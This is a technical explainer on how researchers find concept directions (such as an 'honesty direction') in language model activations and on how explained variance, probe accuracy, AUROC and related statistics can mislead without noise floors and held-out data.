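# What statistics of a concept direction show about whether it is real

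## Concept directions, the statistics reported for them, and four meanings of "real"

A concept direction is a vector inside a language model that researchers take to represent a concept, such as honesty, refusal or sentiment. To find one, they run the model on example texts, record the numbers it computes, and look for a pattern that correlates with the concept. The result is only a list of numbers, so researchers need evidence to justify a name like "honesty direction". They usually cite a statistic, such as a share of variance, a classifier's accuracy, or a measure of how far apart two groups of examples lie. How well such a statistic supports calling the direction real depends on how it is calculated and on what "real" means.

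### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the current vectors, brings in information from other tokens, and adds its result to them. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

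An activation vector is the list of numbers in the residual stream at one layer, for one token. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) uses Llama 2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta with 32 layers and activation vectors of 4,096 numbers, so each vector is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A vector's projection, or score, is how far that point lies along a given direction in the space. To calculate it, one multiplies the vector and the direction entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the direction's length.

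The linear representation hypothesis is the expectation that concepts appear as directions. It grew out of work on word vectors, where subtracting "queen" from "king" gives roughly the same vector as subtracting "woman" from "man", as if one direction stood for gender. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a formal version, in which an activation vector is the sum of one vector for each concept present in the text. Model architecture also gives reasons to expect concepts to appear as directions. Braun points out that neural networks consist largely of matrix multiplications, which handle information along a direction with little distortion, and that many models regularly rescale their activations, which favours storing information in a vector's direction over its length.

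The strong version of the hypothesis, that every concept a model uses is a direction, is false because some models represent the days of the week as a circle, which takes two dimensions. The weak version is that some concepts are directions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, object that nobody could refute this, because a defender can always reply that a failed concept was not one of the "some". They conclude that a testable claim has to name one model, one place in it, one concept and one set of data. "The honesty direction" is therefore shorthand for something narrower, such as the direction for honesty at layer 13 of a certain model on a certain set of prompts.

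### Three recipes for a direction

For the concept of honesty, for example, *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) puts one of two instructions before the beginning of a true statement. One is to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other is to pretend to be an untruthful one. The two versions form a contrast pair, which is a pair of inputs that should differ only in the concept of interest. Let hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻ be the activation vectors on the honest and dishonest versions of pair i, and let dᵢ = hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻ be their difference.

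To keep the arithmetic visible, suppose that activation vectors had only two entries and that four pairs gave these invented values:

| Pair | Honest | Dishonest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | (2, 1) |
| 2 | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | (2, −1) |
| 3 | (3, 1) | (1, 0) | (2, 1) |
| 4 | (3, 0) | (1, 1) | (2, −1) |

The simplest recipe is the difference of means. With μ⁺ and μ⁻ for the average honest and dishonest activation, and n for the number of pairs,

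v = μ⁺ − μ⁻ = (1/n) Σ dᵢ

The two forms are equal, so v does not depend on how the honest and dishonest examples are paired. Here v = (2, 0), so honesty lies along the first coordinate.

Another recipe uses principal component analysis (PCA), a method for finding the directions along which data vary most. Applied to the pair differences, it looks for the vector u of length 1 that maximizes

Σ (u · dᵢ)²

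In the example this is (1, 0), the same line as before. But a standard PCA routine first subtracts the average of the data, and the average of the differences is exactly the honesty direction. What remains of the four differences is (0, 1), (0, −1), (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the routine returns the second coordinate, which has nothing to do with honesty. Beaglehole and colleagues avoid this by multiplying each difference by +1 or −1 at random, which brings the average close to zero. EasySteer, software by Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) that implements all three recipes, includes a variant that avoids it by subtracting each pair's midpoint from both members. PCA also leaves the direction's sign undetermined, since u and −u fit equally well. EasySteer uses the sign that gives the positive examples the higher average score.

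The remaining recipe trains a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the label from the activation vector. A common choice is logistic regression, which models the probability that an example is honest as

p(h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Training adjusts the weight vector w and the offset b to minimize the loss −Σ [yᵢ log p(hᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − p(hᵢ))], usually with a penalty on large weights. Here yᵢ is 1 for honest examples and 0 for dishonest ones. The researcher then takes w as the concept direction. In the example, w also points along the first coordinate.

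The recipes often give different directions on real activations. A difference of means depends only on the centres of the two groups, whereas a probe also depends on their shape. Linear discriminant analysis, which is closely related to the logistic probe, gives the direction C⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻), where μ⁺ − μ⁻ is the difference of means and C is the covariance matrix within the groups, a table of how the coordinates vary together. If the groups are round clouds, this direction is the same as that of the difference of means. If two coordinates share noise and only one of them carries the honesty signal, the probe also puts weight on the other because that cancels the noise.

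Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, go further and argue that the recipes yield different kinds of object. A difference of means is a displacement from one point in the space to another, while probe weights are a rule for computing a value from a point. If the first coordinate is measured in units ten times smaller, a displacement of 2 along it becomes 20, and the weight that gives the same readout shrinks to a tenth. Measuring the angle between the two objects, or using probe weights as a displacement, therefore presupposes a choice of geometry. This is easy to miss because software stores both as lists of the same length.

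### The statistics

The table gives the usual statistics and their values for the four pairs. In the table, s is an example's score along the direction being tested, C⁺ and C⁻ are the covariance matrices of the honest and dishonest groups, and tr is the trace, which is the sum of the variances of all the coordinates.

| Statistic | Formula | Value here | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | uᵀCu / tr C, with C the covariance of the data under analysis | 80% of the sign-balanced differences | No labels on raw activations; pairs if the data are differences |
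| Accuracy | Share of examples that the probe classifies correctly | 100%, though not held out | Labels |
| AUROC | P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻) | 1 | Labels |
| Margin | Smallest value of tᵢ(w · hᵢ + b) / ‖w‖, with tᵢ = +1 or −1 by class | 0.5 | Labels |
| Discriminability index, d′ | (mean s⁺ − mean s⁻) / √(½(var s⁺ + var s⁻)) | 4 | Labels |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | ‖μ⁺ − μ⁻‖² / (tr C⁺ + tr C⁻) | 4 | Labels |
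| Directional agreement | (1/n) Σ cos(dᵢ, v) | 0.89 | Labels and pairs |

Explained variance is the only statistic listed here that can be computed without any knowledge of the concept. On raw activations, the formula does not use the labels "honest" and "dishonest". On pair differences with random signs, PCA does not require knowing which member of a pair is the honest one, but somebody had to write pairs that differ in honesty. The literature uses the word "unsupervised" loosely. Beaglehole and colleagues list both PCA and the difference of means as "unsupervised probes", although computing a difference of means requires sorting the examples into two classes first.

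Accuracy counts as evidence only on held-out examples, which the researcher sets aside before fitting the direction. It also depends on the probe's threshold, the score that separates the two classes. AUROC, the probability that a random honest example scores above a random dishonest one, depends only on how the examples are ranked. If a new prompt style raised every score by 10, a probe with its old threshold would classify every example as honest and fall to 50% accuracy on balanced data, but its AUROC would not change. The margin is the distance from the threshold to the nearest example, and it is negative if that example is on the wrong side.

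*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) uses this form of the signal-to-noise ratio. The ratio resembles d′, and the two happen to agree in the example, but d′ uses only the spread along the chosen direction, while the ratio counts spread in every direction, including directions unrelated to the concept. Directional agreement is the average cosine between each pair's difference and the mean difference, and it is 1 when all the differences point the same way. Braun notes that it depends on how the points are paired, although the mean difference does not. In the example above, pairing each of the four honest points with a dishonest point that has the same second coordinate can make every difference (2, 0), which raises agreement from 0.89 to 1 without changing the activations.

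Several of these numbers also depend on the scale of the coordinates. If only the second coordinate is multiplied by ten, the honest and dishonest examples remain exactly as easy to tell apart along the difference of means, with AUROC still 1 and d′ still 4. But the signal-to-noise ratio drops from 4 to 0.08 and directional agreement from 0.89 to 0.20. The leading principal component now follows the irrelevant second coordinate, and its explained variance rises to 96%. A real activation space has thousands of coordinates whose scales can affect the statistics in this way. With that many dimensions, even arbitrary labels can produce impressive values, so each statistic should be compared with its noise floor, the value it reaches when the direction carries no information about the concept.

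### Four claims behind one word

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give "Is this the honesty feature?" as an example of a question that leaves its target implicit. They annotated 186 claims from 50 papers on the insides of models and found that roughly half could be read as asserting more than their methods support. With concept directions, much of this gap between claim and evidence comes from the word "real", which can mean at least four things.

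One meaning of "real" is that the direction is stable. A researcher who draws a fresh sample of pairs and repeats the recipe gets nearly the same vector, with a cosine close to 1. Stability rules out an accident of sampling but doesn't establish what the direction represents. For instance, the leading component of raw activations might track text length in every sample. If honest and dishonest examples were equally long, that component would be stable but useless for predicting honesty.

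A direction is decodable if it carries information about the label. Lee and colleagues define decodability for linear readouts in general, requiring that some linear function of the activations predict the label, over a stated distribution of inputs, with an expected error below a stated tolerance. For a single direction, held-out accuracy and AUROC are the natural measures. But in the running example, every honest prompt contains the word "honest" and every dishonest one contains "untruthful". A direction that encoded only which word occurred would separate the classes perfectly, so it would be decodable without being about honesty.

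Specificity is the claim that the direction tracks the intended concept and not another that tends to occur with it. To test it, researchers need examples in which one occurs without the other, such as honest statements after an instruction that never mentions honesty. Joshi and colleagues point out that if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, what a method recovers will not reflect either one separately. Even a direction that passed every such test might not affect what the model does. The model could represent a statement as dishonest without any later layer using that information, in which case altering it would not change the output.

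The last claim is that the model uses the direction. For this, Lee and colleagues require that an intervention that changes the represented value also change the model's output correspondingly. This requirement is about how activations affect the output, while decodability is about the earlier step from input to activations. All the statistics in the table come from stored activations, so none of them measures the effect on output.

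Establishing one of the four claims does not necessarily establish the ones before it. Joshi and colleagues note that if a concept occupies several dimensions, probes trained on different datasets can find different directions. A label can then be easy to decode even though no single vector is stable. A model may well also depend on a direction that mixes honesty with politeness, in which case the direction would be causally important but misnamed.

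## What explained variance measures

A high explained variance means the examples differ more along one direction than along most others, whatever the reason. The top principal component therefore matches a concept only if that concept changes the activations more than anything else that varies in the data.

The same directions can also explain very different shares of the variance in different datasets. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which studies the characters that chat models can play, applied PCA to 377 to 463 role vectors for each of three models. Between 4 and 19 components accounted for 70% of the variance among the roles. The components of this role space accounted for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance across 18,777 responses to prompts from a chat dataset, probably because those responses also differ in content and syntax.

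### What PCA returns for pair differences

Let μ be the average of the pair differences dᵢ, and C their covariance matrix. Without centring, PCA chooses the direction u of length 1 with the largest average (u · dᵢ)². That average equals uᵀMu, where

M = (1/n) Σ dᵢdᵢᵀ = μμᵀ + C

The matrix M is the uncentred second moment. To see why it splits in two, write each difference as dᵢ = μ + eᵢ, where the eᵢ average to zero. When the product is multiplied out, the cross terms cancel, which leaves μμᵀ and the average of eᵢeᵢᵀ, and that average is C. For any direction u,

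uᵀMu = (u · μ)² + uᵀCu

The first term is the squared average shift along u, and the second is the variance of the differences along u. The maximum is at the eigenvector of M with the largest eigenvalue, λ₁, and the explained variance is λ₁ / tr M.

PCA adds the two terms, so a large but inconsistent difference can outweigh a smaller one that appears in every pair. Suppose each pair consists of an honest and a dishonest reply to the same question, and honesty always shifts the activation by 2 along one axis. The length of the reply shifts it along a perpendicular axis. The honest reply is sometimes longer and sometimes shorter, so this shift averages zero, with a standard deviation of 5. Honesty then contributes 2² = 4 to M and length contributes 5² = 25. The first component is therefore the length axis, which is perpendicular to honesty but explains 25/29, or 86%, of the variance in that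 plane.

Honesty would be the top component only if the standard deviation of the length shift were below 2. At exactly 2, every direction in the plane explains the same amount of variance. If the two axes are not perpendicular, the top component is usually a mixture of honesty and length.

Collecting more pairs does not fix this, because M settles at the same values of 4 and 25. More pairs do improve the difference of means. The average length shift over n pairs is typically about 5/√n, or 0.5 for 100 pairs, so the mean difference is about (2, 0.5) and its cosine with the honesty axis is 0.97.

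PCA on raw activations gives the concept even less weight. If the two classes are equally common, each class average lies only half the shift away from the overall average, so honesty contributes 1² = 1 instead of 4. Raw activations also contain whatever the two members of a pair share, such as the question's topic, which subtracting one member from the other would remove. Researchers who use PCA to find a direction for truth without labels therefore depend on data in which little else varies as much as truth does.

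### Centring and random signs

The centring step in standard PCA removes μμᵀ and leaves only C, so the more consistently a concept shifts the activations, the less of its contribution remains. In the example, honesty's contribution falls from 4 to 0, and length explains all of the variance in the plane. If the honesty shift varied from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 0.5, its contribution after centring would be 0.25.

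Beaglehole and colleagues prevent this loss by giving each dᵢ a random sign, which leaves the second moment unchanged because dᵢ and −dᵢ contribute equally to it. Subtracting each pair's midpoint, as EasySteer can do, works for the same reason, since the pair then contributes dᵢ/2 and −dᵢ/2.

*Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) used this approach to find a direction that runs from slow to fast reasoning. The paper took about 4,000 pairs, reversed the differences for half of them, ran PCA on the combined set to get a component and used the labels to choose its sign. It then tested whether the component separated forward from reversed differences in another 2,000 pairs. This test would expose the error in the honesty example, because the length component explains 86% of the variance there but would separate forward from reversed differences no better than chance.

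Flipping signs keeps centring from removing the concept, but it doesn't reduce the effect of a nuisance whose variation is larger than the concept's shift. The recipe in *Representation Engineering* (2023) normalizes the differences before PCA, which limits the influence of pairs that differ a lot. In the example, if the length shifts follow a normal distribution, scaling every difference to unit norm lowers the length component's share of the variance from 86% to about 63%, so it still comes first.

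Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, compared ways to compute a steering vector, which is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They first consider an ideal case in which every positive activation h⁺ equals its negative partner h⁻ plus the same vector v\*. The difference of means then recovers v\* exactly, but PCA of the differences finds no direction because identical differences have no variance. More generally, they prove that the mean difference is the vector v that minimizes the expected value of ‖h⁺ − h⁻ − v‖², the squared distance between a shifted negative activation and its positive partner.

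They then steered Llama-7B-Chat towards seven behaviours, such as refusal and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), and measured the average probability of the multiple-choice answer that showed the behaviour. The difference of means scored highest on all seven, beating the better of two PCA recipes by 7 to 29 percentage points. On corrigibility, the average probability was 86% with the difference of means, 79% with a classifier's weights and 64% with either PCA recipe. A plot of the corrigibility data shows that the positive and negative examples differ along a direction nearly perpendicular to the one PCA found, which explains PCA's lower score. On open-ended questions, the difference of means was best for four behaviours and second to the classifier for the other three.

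These results count most clearly against PCA with centring. In the ideal case, PCA with random signs would also recover v\*, apart from its length and sign. Im and Li's results do not show how much of the damage comes from centring and how much from nuisances with more variance. Their theorem is about distances between activations, so it does not guarantee that the mean difference changes behaviour most.

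### How much variance noise explains

Even data without any structure have a top component. Suppose that a researcher has n = 100 activation vectors with p = 4,096 entries each, and that every entry is independent Gaussian noise with variance σ² = 1. The total variance is about 4,096. After centring, 100 points span at most 99 dimensions, so PCA has to divide all of the variance among 99 components. That gives each about 1%, and chance makes some larger than others. When n and p are both large, the largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance approaches a value known as the Marchenko–Pastur edge:

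λ₊ = σ²(1 + √(p/n))²

Here the variance along the first principal component is (1 + 6.4)² = 54.8, or 1.3% of the total. The true share for any single direction is 1/4,096, or 0.024%. PCA overstates this share because it picks the direction in which these 100 samples happen to vary most.

Now suppose that each vector also contains a planted direction, so that it equals zv plus noise, where z is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The planted direction adds ‖v‖² units of variance. Statisticians call this the spiked covariance model. Pair differences with random signs fit it if z is the sign and v is the concept shift. Nadler (2008), in *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis*, derives what happens as n and p grow in a fixed ratio. The top component carries information about v only if

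‖v‖² > σ²√(p/n)

This is the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché threshold. As *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes* (2026) recounts, it bears the names of the three mathematicians who discovered the transition, for complex-valued data. Above the threshold, the largest eigenvalue and the squared cosine between the top component and v approach

λ₁ = (‖v‖² + σ²)(1 + (p/n)σ²/‖v‖²)

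cos² = (1 − γ/s²) / (1 + γ/s), with γ = p/n and s = ‖v‖²/σ²

With 100 samples, the threshold is 6.4. A planted direction with 20 extra units of variance is well above it and gives λ₁ = 64.0. The total variance is now 4,116, so the top component explains 1.6% of it. This is only slightly more than the 1.3% for pure noise, even though the component now points roughly in the planted direction. Its cosine with that direction is 0.54, while a random direction would typically have a cosine of about 0.016.

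The same formulas give the following values for larger samples:

| Samples | Explained variance, noise only | Explained variance, with planted direction | Cosine with planted direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.3% | 1.6% | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 0.22% | 0.61% | 0.91 |
| 10,000 | 0.07% | 0.52% | 0.99 |

As the number of samples grows, the estimate of the direction improves but explained variance falls, because PCA has less noise to fit. Percentages from studies with different numbers of samples are therefore not directly comparable.

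A planted direction v with 6 extra units of variance falls below the threshold at 100 samples. In the limit, the top principal component is unrelated to v, even though the data vary seven times as much along v as along any other direction. If the sign of each difference is known, the differences can be averaged instead. The noise in an average of 100 differences has a length of about √(p/n) = 6.4, so the mean difference would still have a cosine of 0.36 with v.

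The difference of means also needs enough data. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, used synthetic stories to compute such directions for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts. With 8 stories on each side, two independently computed directions for the same concept had a median cosine of 0.39 to 0.47, depending on the model. With 128 stories, the median was 0.91 to 0.93.

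The formulas assume independent samples and equal noise in every direction. Real activations are noisier in some directions than in others, so 1.3% is not a universal noise floor. Nadler also shows that there is no sharp threshold with finite data. The largest noise eigenvalue can exceed the signal eigenvalue, and the top component then suddenly loses its relation to v.

One alternative is to estimate the floor from the data. *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips* (2020) flips the sign of each entry in the data matrix at random. This keeps the size of each entry but breaks the relationships between coordinates. Giving each difference vector a single random sign would preserve those relationships. A component that explains more variance than the top component of the flipped data reflects coordinates that vary together, but it could still represent reply length instead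 of the concept.

In *The Assistant Axis*, 4 to 19 components explain 70% of the variance in the role vectors. If the vectors were pure noise with equal variance in every dimension, reaching 70% would take more than 160 components, because with 400 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, no component would explain more than about 0.43%. The role vectors therefore have structure, but this comparison doesn't identify what any of the components represents.

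### Large components without a concept

In many language models, one component dominates the activations for a reason unrelated to the content of the text. Some tokens, usually the first one in the text, have a few coordinates with enormous values, known as massive activations. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) proves that one such token is enough to produce a dominant component. Let a be the squared length of the first token's vector and b the sum of the squared lengths of the others. The direction of the first token's vector captures at least a of the total a + b, so the top component of the uncentred data captures at least that much. If a text has 100 tokens and the first vector is 100 times as long as each of the others, the share is at least 10,000/10,099, or 99%.

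Massive activations help to create attention sinks, which are tokens that attract much of the model's attention without contributing much information. In Llama 3 8B, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the contribution that makes the first token's vector grow. The vector then stayed within twice the length of the others, the attention sink disappeared, and the variation was no longer concentrated in one component. So the model uses this component, but its value is largely the same whatever the text is about.

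In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that the top component held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the models they studied. Leaving out the first token reduced its share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B, so this fix does not work for every model.

Delisle and Tan are mainly concerned with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rebuild each activation vector from a few learned directions. Researchers often judge these networks by the share of variance they reproduce. On Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan's autoencoders reproduced 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the top component. If that component holds a share w of the variance and the autoencoder reproduces it almost perfectly, the share of the remaining variance it misses is about 1/(1 −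 w) times the share of the total variance it misses. For this model the factor was about 890.

Older models show a similar pattern. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) examined "rogue dimensions", a few coordinates that dominate measures of similarity between activations. These coordinates responded especially to full stops and to the first position in the text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, pairs of tokens in first position had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, whatever the tokens were. For tokens elsewhere, the average was 0.62 in GPT-2 and 0.56 in RoBERTa.

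Contrast pairs remove part of this problem. If both activations come from the same position and contain the same outlier, it cancels in the difference. It remains if, for instance, only one of the two replies ends in a full stop.

Data that come in a sequence can produce a large top component even without outliers. In a random walk, each point equals the previous one plus a random step:

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + ξₜ

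Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, show that for a long walk in a space with many more dimensions than steps, component k explains a share of

6 / (π²k²)

In PCA of a random walk in many dimensions, the first component explains about 61% of the variance, the second about 15%, and the first 12 together 95%. Random steps in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another, so they have no preferred direction. But two points on the walk share all the steps taken before the earlier point, so nearby points are similar. The main pattern is the slow drift from one end of the walk to the other, and PCA assigns most of the variance to it. The walk's score on the first component follows half a cosine wave, which looks like a smooth trend.

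The result holds for any distribution of steps with zero mean and finite covariance, as long as the steps vary in many more dimensions than there are steps. The residual stream is also a running total, so PCA on one token's activations across all layers might give a large, smooth first component simply because the layer updates accumulate. Those updates are not independent random steps, so 61% is a benchmark for this kind of data, not a prediction.

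Moore and Ahmed (2017), in *High Dimensional Random Walks Can Appear Low Dimensional*, had obtained the same formula while studying the evolution of influenza. They also give a way to detect when a walk only appears low-dimensional. They computed the components on the first half of a walk and measured how much variance those components explained in the second half. The first component's advantage largely disappeared. When they simulated a 100-dimensional walk that actually moved more in 14 of its dimensions, the method detected this.

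Measuring explained variance on new data also helps distinguish a real direction from noise when the samples are independent. In the earlier example with 100 samples, the top component explained 1.3% of the variance for pure noise and 1.6% with the planted direction. On new samples, the formulas give 0.024% and 0.17%, so the ratio grows from 1.2 to about 7.

### Concepts with little variance

It is also a mistake to dismiss a direction because it explains little variance. *Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned a model on one dataset and then on another, and found that a linear probe could identify from the activations which dataset the model had learned first. The first ten principal components together explained less than 30% of the variance, and the datasets overlapped completely on a plot of the first two. Someone who looked only at that plot would have wrongly concluded that the model did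 not represent the order of its training.

Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper*, argue that concepts typically have low variance. They studied 17 language models and 27 concepts defined by pairs of words, such as different forms of a verb, and computed a difference of means for each concept in each model. They then scored how each direction was spread over high-variance and low-variance axes. The score is 0 for a direction spread over the axes in proportion to their variance, and negative for one that lies more along the low-variance axes. The average score was negative in all 17 models, with an overall mean of −0.28.

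But random directions also score between −0.16 and −0.28 on this measure. A few axes hold much of the variance, so a random direction, which is spread evenly over all the axes, also lies mostly along low-variance ones. The concept directions lay further towards the low-variance end than random directions in the same model in 13 of the 17 models. The exceptions were two Llama 3.2 models, Mistral-7B and OLMoE. Acharya and colleagues also found negative values for sparse autoencoder features, from −0.19 to −0.28, but these are within the range for random directions across the models.

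The variance in this study is that of the unembedding matrix, not of the model's activations. This matrix contains one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the model multiplies these vectors with its final activation to score the possible next tokens. Apart from the effect of the model's final normalization, changing the activation along a low-variance axis has little direct effect on the scores, but activations could still vary widely along that axis. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that the activations may have a different spectrum, and that they can't tell from their word pairs what happens with abstract concepts such as honesty.

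Experiments on small networks, where researchers control what the model has to compute, give better evidence that variance is a poor guide to importance. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a network to compute two properties of a list of 32 zeros and ones, with a separate output for each. The easy property was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The network learned to compute both perfectly on new lists, so the two properties were equally important to its task.

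*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which discusses this experiment later, reports that the easy property explained over 50% of the variance in the layer before the output and the hard one about 5%. These percentages come from predicting the activations from the known value of each property, so they do not depend on PCA finding the right direction. On a plot of the first two principal components, the examples formed two clusters that reflected only the easy property. When Lampinen and colleagues kept just those two components, the network's accuracy was still perfect on the easy property, but its accuracy on the hard one was no better than chance until they kept at least four.

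Tests also showed that the network used both directions. Adding or subtracting the difference vector for one property could reverse every answer about that property without changing any answer about the other. Reversing the answers about the hard property took a smaller change, as expected if its two values lie closer together. Similarly, in language models, a direction for people's birth years affects the answers despite having far less variance than the top component.

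Part of the gap came from the order of learning. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard property first, the gap narrowed, although the easy property still explained more variance. Another part arose because a network can compute the hard property in several ways, which can spread it over several patterns of activation. Properties present in 10% of the training examples also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in half, even though the network had learned both perfectly.

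The bias towards easy properties appeared in several kinds of network, including transformers, but it was not universal. In image networks with residual connections, an object's shape explained more variance than its colour, although the networks learned colour faster. In networks trained with Adam, a common training method, and moderate dropout (randomly switching off units during training), the hard property explained slightly more variance than the easy one. Researchers therefore cannot correct for the bias by assuming that important or complex concepts always lie in the smaller components.

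## Accuracy and margins against chance in high-dimensional spaces

Probes and differences of means use the labels to compute a direction meant to separate the classes. With thousands of dimensions and a few hundred examples, a separating direction exists even if the labels are random, so accuracy and margins can be very high by chance.

### Why a probe can fit any labels

In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover worked out how many labellings a linear classifier can reproduce. There are 2ᵐ ways to divide m points into two classes. If the points lie in p dimensions and the boundary is a flat surface through the origin, the number of labellings it can separate perfectly is

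C(m, p) = 2 Σ (m−1 choose k), summed over k = 0, 1, …, p − 1

Four points in a plane, for example, have 16 labellings, and a line through the origin can separate 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 of them. The formula requires general position, which means any p or fewer of the points are linearly independent. Points made of independent Gaussian noise meet this condition with probability 1.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof. Suppose that a boundary separates m points and a new point arrives. If the boundary can pass exactly through the new point without changing the other labels, a slight tilt puts the point on either side, so the old labelling extends to two new ones. Otherwise it extends to only one. Forcing the boundary through a given point removes one degree of freedom, so C(m, p − 1) labellings extend in both ways, and

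C(m + 1, p) = C(m, p) + C(m, p − 1)

Starting from a single point, which has two labellings, and repeating this step gives the formula.

If m is no larger than p, the sum contains every binomial coefficient and C(m, p) = 2ᵐ, so every labelling is separable. This also follows from linear algebra, because if the activation vectors hᵢ are linearly independent, the equations w · hᵢ = tᵢ have a solution w for any target values tᵢ, including randomly assigned labels of +1 and −1. Perfect training accuracy on 200 prompts in a 4,096-dimensional space is therefore no evidence of a concept.

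*Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) notes that the fraction of labellings that are separable falls to one half when there are twice as many points as dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions the formula gives an abrupt drop, from 98% of labellings for 8,000 points to 50% for 8,192 and 1% for 8,400.

Real activations may not be in general position. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) shows that the limit then depends on the number of dimensions the data span. If all activations lay in a 50-dimensional subspace, a probe could fit most labellings of up to about 100 points, so perfect accuracy on 1,000 points would be informative. But even slight random variation outside the subspace restores general position, and a probe without a penalty on large weights can use that variation to fit the labels.

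### Two classes of pure noise

Suppose that a researcher has n = 100 "honest" and 100 "dishonest" activation vectors, and that each of their p = 4,096 entries is independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. The labels mean nothing. Each entry of a class average has variance 1/100, so each entry of the difference of means v has variance 2/100, and the length of v is about

√(2p/n) = √(2 × 4,096/100) = 9.05

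The average honest and dishonest scores along v are exactly that far apart, and the scores within each class have a standard deviation of about 1. The class means are therefore about nine standard deviations apart, every example falls on the correct side of the midpoint, and the AUROC is 1.

The classes separate because each example helped determine the direction. An honest vector h has a squared length of about 4,096 and contributes h/100 to the honest average, so its dot product with its own contribution is about 41. Dividing this by the length of v gives 4.5, half the distance between the classes. Its dot products with the other 199 contributions average zero and produce only the spread of 1. A new vector made no contribution to v, so its score averages zero whichever label it has, and accuracy on new data is 50%.

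A probe can do even better on the training examples. The smallest weight vector that solves w · hᵢ = ±1 for all 200 examples puts each one about √((4,096 − 200)/200) = 4.4 noise standard deviations from the boundary. All the honest examples then have the same score, as do all the dishonest ones, so d′ is infinite. The probe has only memorized 200 random labels, even though a margin this large looks like robust separation.

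The signal-to-noise ratio divides the squared length of v by the total variance in the two classes. For pure noise it is

(2p/n) / (p + p) = 1/n = 0.01

The number of dimensions cancels. The floor remains 1/n even if the noise is stronger in some directions than in others, because the numerator and denominator grow together.

For directional agreement, the average cosine between each pair difference dᵢ and v, suppose that the researcher pairs the vectors arbitrarily. Each difference has a length L of about √(2p) = 90.5. If all the differences have exactly this length, the average cosine is

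(1/n) Σ (dᵢ · v)/(L‖v‖) = ‖v‖²/(L‖v‖) = ‖v‖/L

The average cosine is 9.05/90.5 = 0.1, or 1/√n. The individual cosines vary by only about 0.016, so all 100 differences would appear to point in v's direction. With ten pairs, noise alone would give an average cosine of 0.32.

| Statistic for the difference of means | Same data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 50% |
| AUROC | 1 | 0.5 |
| d′ | about 9 | 0 |
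| Margin | about 1.8 | negative |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Directional agreement | 0.10 | 0 |

The same meaningless labels give a d′ of 9, which would normally seem enormous, and a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.01, which would normally seem negligible. The ratio has the same floor on new data because calculating it requires recomputing the class averages. To remove the floor, one can compute the mean difference separately on each half of the data and replace its squared length with the dot product of the two estimates, which averages zero for noise.

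The problem with directional agreement can be fixed in a similar way. Braun also considers the cosines between pair differences, which average zero for noise because no difference contributes to another. If n differences have equal lengths and their average cosine with one another is r, their agreement with the mean is √(r + (1 − r)/n). With 100 pairs, an agreement of 0.3 therefore corresponds to an r of only 0.08.

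The value of 9 for d′ depends on noise being equally strong in every direction. For noise with covariance matrix C, the effective number of dimensions is about (tr C)²/tr(C²), which replaces p in √(2p/n). With 50 effective dimensions, the value would be about 1.

### What held-out data repairs

Testing on new examples removes the advantage that training examples have from helping to determine the direction. Suppose that honesty shifts the activations by 4 noise standard deviations, so that a perfect direction would classify 98% of examples correctly. With 100 examples per class, d′ on the training data is about 10, compared with about 9 for pure noise, so the two cases are hard to tell apart. On new data, d′ is about 1.6, which corresponds to 79% accuracy, compared with 0 for pure noise. Held-out accuracy measures how good the estimated direction is, so it can understate how much information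 the activations contain.

Test accuracy has sampling error. With 200 test examples, a direction unrelated to the concept scores between about 43% and 57% in 95% of cases. The test examples must also be independent of the training examples. If the two members of a contrast pair share a topic, and one is in the training set while the other is in the test set, accuracy can fall below 50% because the test example resembles a training example with the opposite label.

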